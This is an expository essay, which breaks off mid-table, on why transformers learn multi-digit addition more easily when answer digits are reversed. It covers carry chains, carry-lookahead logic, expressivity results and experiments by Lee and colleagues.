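# Reversed digit order and carries in transformers trained on arithmetic

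## Adding with carries, and two ways to write the answer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, writes text from left to right, one piece at a time. It can learn to answer sums, and if its training examples are written in the usual way, it writes the leading digit of the answer first. The addition method that children learn at school starts with the ones and reaches the leading digit last. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained small models on both orders and found that they learned addition from fewer examples, and more accurately, when the training data gave the answer's digits in reverse. There are two common explanations for the mistakes that models make under the usual order. The model may add much as people do but have to work out its carries too early, or it may use some procedure other than addition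 with carries.

### Column addition

In 128 + 367, the two numbers being added are called the operands. To add them in columns, we line them up, ones under ones and tens under tens, and work from right to left.

| Column | Operand digits | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8, 7 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 2, 6 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
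| Hundreds | 1, 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The column sum is the sum of the operand digits in one place, before any carry is added. In the ones column it is 15. Each place holds only one digit, so the 5 stays and the 1, which stands for ten ones, moves to the tens column as a carry. The column sum there is 8, and adding the carry gives a total of 9. There is no carry into the hundreds column, and the answer is 495. With two operands a carry is never more than 1, because the largest total in a column is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19.

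In standard order, which Lee and colleagues call the plain format, the training example for this sum is 128+367=495. In reversed order it is 128+367=594, where 594 means "five ones, nine tens, four hundreds". The operands are unchanged here, but some experimenters reverse them too. For example, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) writes 347 + 231 = 578 as 743 + 132 = 875.

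Both versions of an answer contain the same information, and a trivial program can convert one into the other. The formats can also differ in small ways besides order. Lee and colleagues found that padding with zeros improved results in both orders. They then replaced the zeros with a dollar sign at each end of the example, but only in the reversed format.

### How a transformer writes a sum

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Lee and colleagues give every character its own token, so the prompt 128+367= is eight tokens long. To choose the next token, the model turns each token so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position. After the last layer,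 the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary and outputs one of the most likely.

Each forward pass through a transformer's layers produces one token. The main model of Lee and colleagues has six layers, regardless of how many digits the operands have. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of theoretical results, describes this fixed depth as a sharp limit on tasks that need many sequential steps.

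After each pass, the model adds the new token to the text and runs again, and the new pass can attend to the prompt and to everything written since. A model that works this way is called autoregressive, and writing more tokens gives it more computation. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies the scratchpad, the working that a model writes out before its answer. The paper notes that a transformer lacks recurrent connections, the loops through which some other networks update an internal state from step to step, and that intermediate tokens can stand in for such a state.

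A reversed answer gives the model some of the same help without extra tokens, because the model can recover the carries even though they aren't written out. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a paper on models that can fill in tokens in any order, points out that a correct answer digit and the operand digits in its column together determine the carry into the next column. For example, if the operand digits sum to 9, an answer digit of 0 means there is a carry into the next column, and an answer digit of 9 means there is none.

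Training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each digit from the prompt and the correct earlier digits rather than from its own output. A single example in standard order thus contains three predictions: 4 from the prompt, 9 from the prompt and 4, and 5 from the prompt and 49. In reversed order, the model predicts 5 from the prompt, 9 from the prompt and 5, and 4 from the prompt and 59.

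During training the model sees the correct earlier digits, but at test time it sees the digits it has written itself, including any wrong ones. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that critics of autoregressive models often confuse these two phases. One common criticism is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token text has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. A three-digit answer has only about a 3% chance, whichever order its digits are written in, so accumulation alone cannot explain why the order matters.

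All this assumes one token per digit, but many models group digits together. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. These newer models produce 495 as a single token in one forward pass, so order matters only between tokens, when a number is long enough to need several. How the digits of these longer numbers are grouped also matters. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization Counts*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added better when commas forced them to group digits from the right, so that the tokens of the operands lined up with those of the answer. Comparing published results therefore requires knowing which scheme each model uses, but only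 11 of the 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed mentioned it.

### A carry from two columns away

In 128 + 367, a model can write the leading 4 first using only the hundreds and tens columns. The tens digits sum to 8, and a carry from the ones would raise that only to 9, so no carry can enter the hundreds.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the example 147 + 255 = 402. The hundreds digits sum to 3, so the leading digit of the answer is 3 or 4, depending on whether a carry arrives from the tens. The tens digits sum to 9, and a column that sums to 9 sends a carry only if it receives one. The ones column does produce a carry, since 7 + 5 = 12. This raises the tens sum to 10, which leaves a 0 in the tens and carries 1 to the hundreds, making the leading digit 4. If 255 is changed to 252, the sum becomes 399, so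 changing the last digit of one operand can change the first digit of the answer.

In reversed order the model writes 2, then 0, then 4. When it predicts the hundreds digit, the 0 is already in its context. Since the tens digits being added are 4 and 5, a 0 in that column means that a 1 carries into the hundreds. In standard order the model has to write the 4 first, so it must work out the carry through all three columns in a single forward pass.

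In longer numbers, a carry can travel through more columns. 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4445 + 5555 is 10000, because the carry from the last column passes through the other three, where each pair of digits adds up to 9. A run of columns like this is called a carry chain. Long chains are rare in random sums because only 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model can score well on random problems while handling chains badly.

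### Two readings of the errors

Suppose a model that writes its answers in standard order, leading digit first, answers 147 + 255 with 302 instead of 402. On the carry-burden reading, the model understands column addition but could not get the carry to the front in time. Lee and colleagues explain their results in a similar way: in standard order the model has to learn a function of all the operand digits, while in reversed order each digit depends on only two operand digits and a carry.

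If that is right, errors should occur mostly on sums where a distant carry decides a high digit, and the wrong digits should be off by one, like the 3 in 302. The model should get sums without undecided columns right. It should also make fewer errors if it can work out the carries before it answers, for instance on a scratchpad.

On the different-algorithm reading, the models make errors because they don't perform exact addition with carries. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in Llama3-8B and three other pretrained models and found many that respond to simple numerical patterns. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of answers in that range. They conclude that the models combine many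 such rules into a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorization. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute elementary addition in current language models to pattern matching.

A model of this kind should also fail on sums where no carry is in doubt. Its errors might depend on the range or familiarity of the operands, and they need not be off by one. Giving it space to work out the carries would help little, because it was not computing carries. The evidence from Nikankin and colleagues does not bear directly on digit order, however, because they chose prompts whose answers are a single token, so their models never had to write one digit before another.

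The success of reversed training is some evidence for the carry-burden reading, but not proof. The model that writes 594 and the model that writes 495 come from separate training runs and may have learned different procedures. The first model's correct answers therefore don't show that the second uses the same procedure and fails because it lacks enough computation to complete it.

The two readings can also overlap. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models use a carry rule that looks only one column ahead. To write the hundreds digit, the model checks the tens column. If the digits there sum to 10 or more, it adds a carry; if they sum to 8 or less, it adds none; if they sum to 9, it guesses. On 147 + 255 it would be right half the time. Its errors fit the carry-burden reading because they fall on undecided columns and are off by one. But the rule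 is not exact addition, so it also counts as a different algorithm. I would expect chain length to be more informative than the location of the errors. The short rule fails half the time whenever the next column sums to 9, however long the chain, whereas a model that uses the full calculation but runs out of layers should manage short chains and get worse on long ones.

### Can it, does it, and from how much data

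The claim that transformers "cannot add" from left to right may mean that no setting of the weights computes the correct digits, that training fails to find such a setting, or that training finds one only with a great many examples. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Bachmann and Nagarajan recall that, by the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities, so a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can fit any task, including one that requires looking ahead. Whether a particular small network is expressive enough has to be tested. In their tokenization study, Baeumel and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters on sums up to 999. With single-digit tokens and standard order, the four best saved models, each from a different random starting point, solved all 500 unseen test problems.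 For numbers of this size, then, four layers are enough to account for the carries when predicting the leading digit first.

Those models also show that training can find a solution, but not how often, because Baeumel and colleagues selected them for their accuracy. Standard order probably makes a solution harder to learn, because the training loss at each position scores only the current digit, while the correct choice of that digit can depend on columns whose digits come later. Baeumel and colleagues call this a gap between gradient reward and task requirement, and reversing the digit order removes it.

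Teacher forcing also makes some digits easier to predict than others. Given the correct 4 in 147 + 255, a model can find the tens digit without looking ahead. The hundreds digits add up to only 3, so the tens column must have produced a carry, and since its own digits add up to 9, it must show a 0. Almost all the difficulty is in the first digit. Bachmann and Nagarajan found an extreme case in a path-finding task on simple graphs, where the correct earlier steps made the later ones trivial to predict and the models never learned the one early step that required looking ahead. Addition is less extreme, and some models do learn it, because most sums can be settled by looking at one or two columns.

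The two sets of experiments differ most clearly in the amount of training data. Lee and colleagues' standard-order model levelled off at a little over 85 percent accuracy with 10,000 training examples. Baeumel and colleagues' perfect models each processed at least ten million examples, drawn from only about half a million possible problems, so their training covered nearly every possible sum outside the test set, most of them many times. Lee and colleagues' model was the larger, with six layers and 10.6 million parameters, so its plateau was probably not caused by a lack of layers. The plateau instead suggests that a model needs more data to learn to work out carries ahead of time.

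## What must be known before each digit is written

How much work it takes to settle a carry ahead of time follows from the rule for a single column. Number the columns from the right, with 0 for the ones. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the operand digits in column i, cᵢ the carry that enters the column and sᵢ the answer digit. No carry enters the ones column, so c₀ = 0, and from there

sᵢ = the last digit of aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

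cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

Each carry depends on the one before it, so working out the carry into the leading column of a ten-digit sum one column at a time takes nine steps. At one step per layer, a six-layer transformer can't finish these in a single forward pass. It must either compute the carry in fewer sequential steps or write the digits in an order that spreads the steps over several passes.

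### Access to the digits, and work on them

Lee and colleagues support their case for reversed order with two lemmas. According to Lemma 1, an algorithm that writes a sum from the highest digit down must have access to all the digits of both operands from the moment it writes its first digit. According to Lemma 2, there is an algorithm that writes the sum from the lowest digit up and needs, at each position, only the two operand digits there and the carry from the previous position. On this basis, they call the function that standard order requires "global" and the one that is enough in reversed order "local".

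Lemma 1 holds because a carry chain can reach from the last column to the first, as in 4445 + 5555. The lemma is about access to the operand digits, and a transformer has access to all of them through attention before it writes anything, because they are in the prompt. Lemma 1 would rule out a machine that read the operands one column at a time from the left and had to answer as it went. For a transformer, the difficulty of standard order depends on how many layers and how much width and numerical precision it takes to compute a carry from those digits, and on how hard it is for training to find the weights. The lemma also describes the worst case. In many sums, such as 128 + 367, the top two columns determine the leading digit.

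Lemma 2 leaves a smaller gap, because a reversed answer does not include the carry. The model has to recover it from the two operand digits in the next lower column and, if they sum to 9, the answer digit there. Each step therefore depends on up to five visible digits, however long the operands are.

### Three kinds of column

A column that sums to 10 or more sends a carry whether or not it receives one from the right. A column that sums to 8 or less never sends a carry, even if it receives one. A column that sums to 9 sends a carry only if it receives one.

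The same three labels apply to a block of neighbouring columns. A block made of two smaller ones takes the upper part's label if that part sends or stops. If the upper part is undecided, the block takes the lower part's label.

| | Lower part sends | Lower part stops | Lower part undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper part sends** | sends | sends | sends |
| **Upper part stops** | stops | stops | stops |
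| **Upper part undecided** | sends | stops | undecided |

This operation is associative because a block takes the label of its leftmost decided column, or stays undecided if it has none, however we group its columns. We can therefore merge many pairs of columns at once instead of working through them from right to left.

Take 38472 + 21529 = 60001.

| Column | Operand digits | Column sum | State | Carry in | Answer digit |
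|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-thousands | 3, 2 | 5 | stops | 1 | 6 |
| Thousands | 8, 1 | 9 | undecided | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4, 5 | 9 | undecided | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 7, 2 | 9 | undecided | 1 | 0 |
| Ones | 2, 9 | 11 | sends | 0 | 1 |

To write the leading digit, we need the combined label of the four lower columns. In the first round, the thousands and hundreds merge into an undecided block, while the tens and ones merge into a block that sends a carry. In the second round, these two merge into a block that sends a carry, so the leading digit is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The recurrence would have taken four steps. Each round halves the number of blocks, so the depth of the computation grows with the logarithm of the length. Adding 64 columns takes six rounds, and adding 1,000 takes ten. If the last digit of 21529 were 7, all four lower columns would be undecided. No carry enters from the right, so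 none would come out, and the answer would be 59999.

Chip designers have used this method for decades. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* labels the three states "kill", "generate" and "propagate" and combines them over intervals that double in size. The simpler ripple-carry adder follows the recurrence. McLellan explains in *Carry* (2019), a post on the chip-design company Cadence's blog, that a 64-bit ripple-carry adder can take 129 gate delays to finish, and that a carry-lookahead adder avoids most of the wait by working out in advance whether each group of bits will pass a carry along. Interpretability researchers have since looked for the same three states inside trained transformers.

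### How often a carry stays open

If all digits are equally likely, the two digits in a column sum to 10 or more 45% of the time, which sends a carry, and to 8 or less 45% of the time, which sends none. In the other 10% of cases they sum to 9, and the column sends a carry only if it receives one. The carry into a high column is therefore still unknown after checking the m columns to its right only if all m sum to 9. This has probability 0.1 to the power m, or 10% for one column, 1% for two and 0.1% for three. The formula applies only until the ones column is checked, which always settles the carry because a sum of 9 there receives no carry and sends none.

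In binary addition, two of the four possible bit pairs leave the carry undecided, so it remains undecided after m columns with probability 0.5 to the power m. Decimal addition gives a model far fewer examples of long carry chains than binary addition would.

The next few figures come from no paper and are plain arithmetic on these odds. Suppose that a model writes three-digit sums in standard order by the one-column rule of Baeumel and colleagues, and flips a coin whenever the next column is undecided. It can read the ones column exactly, so it can go wrong in two places: at an undecided hundreds column, which determines whether the answer has a thousands digit, and at an undecided tens column. In 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sums neither column is undecided, and the model is always right. In the other 19%, one coin flip decides the outcome. This is true even when both columns are undecided, provided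 that the model keeps its second digit consistent with its first. Its score on whole sums is

0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.905.

A rule that cannot follow a carry chain would thus get more than 90% of random three-digit sums right. The standard-order model of Lee and colleagues scored slightly lower, with 87% on 10,000 random sums, so it either had not fully learned the one-column rule, did worse than chance on the undecided columns, or made other mistakes as well. The models that Baeumel and colleagues trained on sums up to 999 scored perfectly, so they must have done more than look one column ahead. In a random test of 500 such problems, the tens column is undecided in about 50, and guessing at random would get about half of those wrong.

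The rules' scores differ more on longer numbers. On ten-digit sums, the one-column rule would score only about 64.5%, but a model that looked three columns ahead and then guessed would score about 99.7%. Even a very high score on random sums therefore doesn't establish that a model can handle arbitrarily long carry chains. A test of that ability has to include long chains on purpose.

### How many digits a prediction depends on

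*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) divides the positions a model must find for each answer digit into two sets: the two operand digits in the same column, and all other positions that determine the incoming carry. The second set always lies in the next lower column when the digits are reversed, but its size varies from sum to sum in standard order.

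On average, the two orders require almost the same number of digits. In standard order, a high digit depends on its own two digits and an average of 1.11 lower columns, or about 4.2 digits in total. In reversed order, the average is 4.1: two digits in the column, two in the column below, and one answer digit in the 10% of cases where the column below is undecided. The orders differ in rare cases. The leading digit of an n-digit sum can depend on all 2n operand digits in standard order, while reversed order never requires more than five digits.

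Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a formal measure of this kind, the globality degree. For a task with n input tokens, it is the smallest number k such that some set of k tokens, together with a count of how often each token appears in the input, carries non-negligible information about the answer. "Non-negligible" means shrinking no faster than some power of 1/n as n grows. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task if and only if its globality degree stays constant as n grows. They prove only that high globality prevents learning, and only for one variant of a graph-cycle task, under technical assumptions.

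Their clearest example is parity. The inputs are random values of +1 and −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. Guessing the product from any k − 1 of these values is no better than chance, so the globality degree is k. If the model writes out the running products first, each one depends only on the previous product and one new value, and the degree falls to 2. For tasks with several output tokens, Abbe and colleagues count the input and previously written tokens needed at each step and take the largest count.

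By this measure, addition has a globality degree of at most 2 in either order, because the two operand digits in a column narrow the answer digit from ten possibilities to two. Standard-order addition therefore doesn't face the barrier that parity does, even though its leading digit, like a parity, can depend on every input digit. The measure concerns a model's initial progress on a task, and Abbe and colleagues note that for step-by-step outputs it is mostly relevant where initial progress leads to full learning. A model can make progress on standard-order addition at once but may take a long time to gain the last 10% of accuracy. This account fits the data better than the contrast between "global" and "local" functions does, since a standard-order model quickly becomes fairly good and then improves slowly. Researchers who write transformer algorithms in a small programming language called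 RASP-L have used a related idea of simplicity to explain failures on longer numbers.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists often compare a transformer's forward pass to a circuit, a network of logical gates. In their survey of such results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain that the comparison fits because transformers process all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

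Two classes of circuit, AC⁰ and TC⁰, are relevant to addition. Both have a fixed depth, a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length, and gates that accept any number of inputs. AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), TC⁰ circuits can simulate any fixed-depth transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and AC⁰ circuits can simulate any whose precision stays constant. Such a transformer therefore cannot perform a task outside both classes in a single forward pass once the input is long enough.

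Adding two numbers lies inside even the smaller class. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the recurrence with a direct test. The test finds the nearest lower column that generates a carry and the nearest lower column that stops one. A carry reaches the current column exactly when the generating column is the nearer of the two, so no other carry has to be computed first. Pairwise merging takes logarithmic depth because each merge has only two inputs, but gates with many inputs can do the whole search in a fixed number of layers, as can attention, which compares many positions at once.

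From this test, Feng and colleagues derive two theorems about transformers that write a sum in standard order. At constant precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can add numbers of any length n if its width grows as n². At logarithmic precision, which they use to model ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neither depth nor width has to grow.

Their constant-precision construction is instructive. Attention first copies all the operand digits to the current position. Feed-forward layers then compute every column sum, every carry and every digit of the answer, and a final block picks out the one digit to write next. The model works out the entire sum on every pass and throws away all but one digit. (The printed formula for the carries contains a slip: it lets a column that sums to 8 pass a carry along. Changing the threshold to 9 repairs it, and the theorem stands.)

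So transformers have no general limit that prevents them from adding from left to right. However, these existence proofs use weights set by hand and give no reason to expect that training will find such weights. They also make it harder to predict how errors depend on chain length. A model that merges neighbouring columns, one round per layer, should fail once chains exceed a certain length. A model that looks up the nearest decided column has no such limit, as long as its attention is sharp enough. Accuracy that falls with chain length would therefore point to the merging method or a similar one, but steady accuracy would not rule out that the model computes carries.

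Adding many numbers is harder than adding two. Feng and colleagues prove that at constant precision and fixed depth, a transformer needs a width that grows faster than any power of the input length to add many numbers or to multiply two. A smaller network that could do either could also compute majority, which AC⁰ circuits cannot. Logarithmic precision removes this obstacle. In multiplication, column sums can far exceed 19, so the three states no longer describe a column.

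Reversed order needs a simpler mechanism. *Position Coupling* (2024) assigns the same position number to digits of equal place value, so the model does not have to learn to line up the columns. With this numbering and a reversed answer, the paper proves that a single layer with two attention heads can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of the list of numbers at each position. For d = 64, that is more than eight million digits. One head reads the two operand digits in the current column, while the other recovers the carry from the three digits in the next lower column. A one-layer, two-head model trained on sums of up to five digits developed very similar attention patterns, so in this case training found something close to the construction.

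*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) proves a similar result for more than two operands, with one layer and four heads, if the model also writes the running totals in reverse. For 057 + 048 + 096, the model writes 000, 750, 501 and 102, which reduces the task to a series of two-number additions.

The experiments in *Position Coupling* fit the view that standard order requires more computation. Models with one layer and four heads generalized almost perfectly to numbers longer than those in training when the answers were reversed and padded with zeros. Without reversal, they lost some accuracy even on the lengths they had trained on. Models with six layers and eight heads did better than the small ones when the answers were neither reversed nor padded, but slightly worse when the answers were both. The paper suggests that the larger models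 may do worse in that case because an overly powerful model can learn shortcuts.

Reversal cannot make up for missing position information. *Position Coupling* also proves that a one-layer transformer without position information must write the same first token for any two prompts that contain the same tokens in a different order and end in the same token. For instance, it must start its answers to 12 + 34 and 21 + 43 with the same digit. Such a model could solve at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums, whether it writes the answer in normal or reversed order.

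A transformer can also add exactly without passing carries from column to column. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) gives a two-layer construction for reversed digits in which attention weights each digit by a power of ten. The model in effect treats the lower part of each operand as a single number, adds the two, and subtracts the part of the answer it has already written. The result is an integer from 0 to 19, which is the current column sum including its carry. A similar method would work in standard order, where the model would add the lower parts of the operands and check whether the total reaches the next power of ten.

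This method needs high precision. To tell 9,999,999,999 from 10,000,000,000, a model needs about 33 bits, but 32-bit floating-point numbers have only 24 significant bits. With too little precision, a model using this method would make most of its mistakes near powers of ten, and would therefore get many sums with long carry chains wrong. Its errors would look much like those of a model with too few layers. Sums such as 349 + 249 could distinguish the two. The tens digits sum to 8, so a model that classifies columns can rule out a carry into the hundreds. A model that only estimates sizes has to distinguish 49 + 49 = 98 from 100, and might carry wrongly.

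### The smallest transformer that can add

In 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. He then opened the problem to the public as a contest. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and the verification program also tests ten edge cases, including the longest carry chains. The model must use self-attention and write its answer one token at a time, and the surrounding code may not track carries for it.

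The leaderboard has one list for networks whose weights entrants set by hand and another for networks whose weights must come from a general-purpose training method. A hand-set entry proves that a network of its size can represent addition.

| | Hand-set weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest entry on the leaderboard | 10 parameters | 62 parameters |
| Its accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Layers | 1 | 1 |

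The rules allow reversed digits, so these records do not show what standard order requires. The tables specify the digit order for only one entry, a trained model with 234 parameters and 99.91% accuracy that works with the lowest digit first. One hand-set model, with 36 parameters, weights digits by powers of ten and uses 64-bit numbers, while many other hand-set models detect carries instead.

Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, reports a trained model smaller than the leaderboard's best. It has 57 parameters and solved all 10,010 test problems. Its operands and answers both start with the lowest digit. His account of how it works is not entirely consistent. He first says that a one-layer model must look ahead through the operands because the answer digits it would need do not exist yet. That is true of standard order, but in his format the lower answer digits are already in the text. He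 later writes that the 57-parameter model learned a different mechanism, in which carries do pass through the digits already written.

Long carry chains were still important in training. Zarechnev raised the share of carry-heavy examples from 30% to 80%, then reduced it again on a fixed schedule. With these changes, all three training runs of a 74-parameter model succeeded, compared with about one in ten for a nearly identical earlier model. The cause is uncertain because there were only three runs and he changed the schedule along with the share.

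One estimate, based on hand-set models with 36 to 40 parameters, is that training needs 1.43 times as many parameters as setting the weights by hand. The ratio is 5.7 when compared with the leaderboard's ten-parameter entry. Both figures depend on which parts of a model count as parameters (Papailiopoulos does not count fixed position encodings, for example), so neither is a firm measure of how hard addition is to learn.

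The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest that also counts frozen parameters. In the example in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, the model writes 0011111110, highest digit first. But entrants supply their own code for turning numbers into tokens and back, so they too can reverse the digits.

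## Training small models on both orders: addition

Lee and colleagues made the founding comparison of the two orders. They trained NanoGPT, a small open-source version of the GPT architecture, from random weights on sums of two numbers below 1,000, and tested it on sums not in the training set.

Lee and colleagues balanced their 10,000 training sums by number of digits and number of carries. The set has all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with about 2,500 sums for each number of carries from zero to three. If both operands were drawn at random from 1 to 999, only about one sum in 10,000 would add two one-digit numbers, and sums with one or two carries would outnumber sums with none or three. The balancing improved accuracy. By the odds in the previous section, it also raises the share of three-digit sums with an undecided tens or hundreds column from 19%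 to about 23%.

In the preprint, Lee and colleagues reported that accuracy plateaued at a little over 85% with standard order, while with reversed order the model went from failing at addition to near-perfect accuracy between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. The 2024 conference version gives averages of 92.65% (±2.53) for standard order and 99.87% (±0.24) for reversed order, though another of its tables lists standard order at 88.17%. The standard-order score therefore varies by several points between experiments, while the reversed-order score barely changes.

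### What the delimiters change

Only the reversed examples had dollar signs around them, so the formats differed in more than digit order. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues added dollar signs to the standard format too. With 10,000 examples, this raised its accuracy from 88.17% to 97.76%. Padding every number with zeros to a fixed length instead raised it to 97.74%.

The dollar signs alone thus removed about four fifths of the errors. Models trained on reversed order still learned from fewer examples and reached higher final accuracy, and the delimiters helped them too. With delimiters in both formats, the advantage of reversed order at 10,000 examples shrinks from about twelve percentage points to about two.

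The dollar sign's large effect, which carries do not explain, may be related to operand length. Without delimiters, the standard-order model got 97.0% of sums right when both operands had three digits, but only 61.2% when the first had three digits and the second two, and 27.8% when the first had two digits and the second one. The shorter sums have no more columns to carry through. Weighting the scores by how often each combination of lengths occurs among random numbers gives 92.6%, almost exactly the published average. With the same weighting, about two thirds of the errors come from sums with an operand shorter than three digits, although such sums make up only 19% of the total.

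Accuracy also depended on the order of the operands. It was 91.4% when a two-digit number was followed by a three-digit number, but 61.2% when the three-digit number came first. Swapping the operands doesn't change the carries, which are the same in 45 + 367 and 367 + 45. Lee and colleagues suspect that some combinations of lengths were too rare in the training data.

They also tested 9,900 pairs of operands as both a + b and b + a. The model got both answers right for 8,700 pairs, both wrong for 164, and only one right for the remaining 1,036, so swapping the operands fixed most of its mistakes. A model that failed only because it had too few layers for long carry chains would tend to get both answers wrong.

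Other text in front of the question also helped. Lee and colleagues trained one standard-order model on five operations at once. It solved 87.96% of additions when the prompt contained only the question, and between 96% and 97% when solved examples came first, even when the examples were sines or square roots. For a model trained on addition alone, examples with wrong answers worked nearly as well as correct ones, so the examples can't have been teaching the model to add. The training text runs many sums together, so a sum with nothing before it may be unusual input for the model, and a dollar sign may help by marking where the sum begins. Lee and colleagues do not test this explanation.

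These figures also show that ten thousand examples were enough for the standard-order model to learn to use digits beyond the next column, at least for numbers this short, and that most of its errors had causes other than a failure to do so. On three-digit sums, where the one-column rule would score about 90.5%, the model without delimiters scored 97.0%. Even if all of its errors fell on sums with an undecided column, it would have solved more than four fifths of those sums, where guessing would solve half.

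### Why accuracy jumps

Lee and colleagues compare the sudden success of reversed order with a problem called matrix completion. Imagine a table with a row for every possible first operand and a column for every possible second operand, where each cell holds the sum. A training set fills in some of the cells, and the model has to work out the rest. Because every cell is its row number plus its column number, the table has rank 2, meaning that two simple patterns generate all of it. Any three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth:

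M(i, j) = M(i, j′) + M(i′, j) − M(i′, j′).

(The pseudocode in the paper uses a product rule instead, which fits a multiplication table but not sums.)

Once enough cells are known, each new one makes it possible to compute others, and the table fills up quickly. The number of known cells needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, not the total number of cells. On sums of numbers with up to two digits, a completion algorithm and NanoGPT both became nearly perfect at around 1,500 examples.

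One limit of the comparison with matrix completion is that it ignores digit order. A training set reveals the same cells whether the answer is written as 495 or 594, so matrix completion cannot explain why the two formats produce such different results on three-digit sums.

The other limit is that no completion algorithm can fill the row and column of a number that never occurs in the training data. Lee and colleagues removed 100, 200 or 500 numbers from the training data and tested the model on sums containing them. With 500 numbers missing, the reversed model got all of these sums right and the standard-order model got 94.39% right, about as well as each did with nothing removed. Both models must therefore work with the digits of a number rather than treat it as a single item, which counts against the idea that the standard-order model merely memorizes sums.

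The models had more difficulty when the training data left out a digit in just one place. For example, Lee and colleagues excluded every operand with a 5 in the ones place, then tested the models on sums with such operands. To solve these, a model has to apply what it learned about 5 in the tens and hundreds places to the ones place. The preprint and the conference version give different results.

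| Place without a 5 in training | Standard, preprint | Reversed, preprint | Standard, 2024 | Reversed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 76.70% | 66% | 81.8% (±7.01) | 90.32% (±6.64) |
| Tens | 78.50% | 94.20% | 83.87% (±3.47) | 91.4% (±6.13) |
| Hundreds | 83.45% | 85.45% | 85.88% (±2.45) | 94.47% (±1.99) |

In the preprint, the reversed model did worse than the standard-order model when the ones digit was missing. In the later averages it did better, and the spread is wide enough that the earlier result could have been an unlucky run. No model in either version fully transfers what it knows about a digit from one place to another. People who add in columns use the same table of digit sums in every place, so both orders fall short of the school method here.

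### Scratchpads

In a scratchpad, the model writes out the carries that a reversed answer leaves implicit. In the simplified version, it writes the digit and carry for each column, starting with the ones, and then gives the answer in standard order. In the detailed version, it also copies the remaining digits at every step and writes out each column's addition.

| Format | Tokens per example | Examples needed for 100% | Training tokens |
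|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13 | not reached with 10,000 | – |
| Reversed | 15 | over 4,000 | over 60,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 64 | 2,000 | 128,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 281 | 1,000 | 281,000 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Scratchpads need fewer examples, but reversed order needs the least text. Reversed order also takes less compute to use, because the model writes only a few tokens per answer.

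The scratchpad results fit the carry-burden reading, since a model that has already written the carries can easily put the leading digit first. But a longer text gives the model more forward passes before it answers. To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues replaced the steps of the detailed scratchpad with a row of identical symbols or with random characters. The model needed more examples than with the real steps, so the content of the steps matters as well as their number.

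A related test randomized the digits, the carries or both in the simplified scratchpad but kept the final answers correct. The models learned more slowly but still reached full accuracy with enough examples. A model can therefore learn to write correct sums with the leading digit first even when the working before them is useless. But the model still gets extra forward passes while writing the scratchpad, so this test doesn't show that it could do the same without one.

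### When earlier digits are wrong

Lee and colleagues also tested how much each model relies on the digits it has already written. They gave the models a sum with two answer digits filled in and asked for the third. Either both digits were random wrong ones, or only the second was wrong, by one.

| | Standard, random digits | Reversed, random digits | Standard, off by one | Reversed, off by one |
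|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third digit correct | 49.88% | 81.26% | 99.85% | 90.47% |
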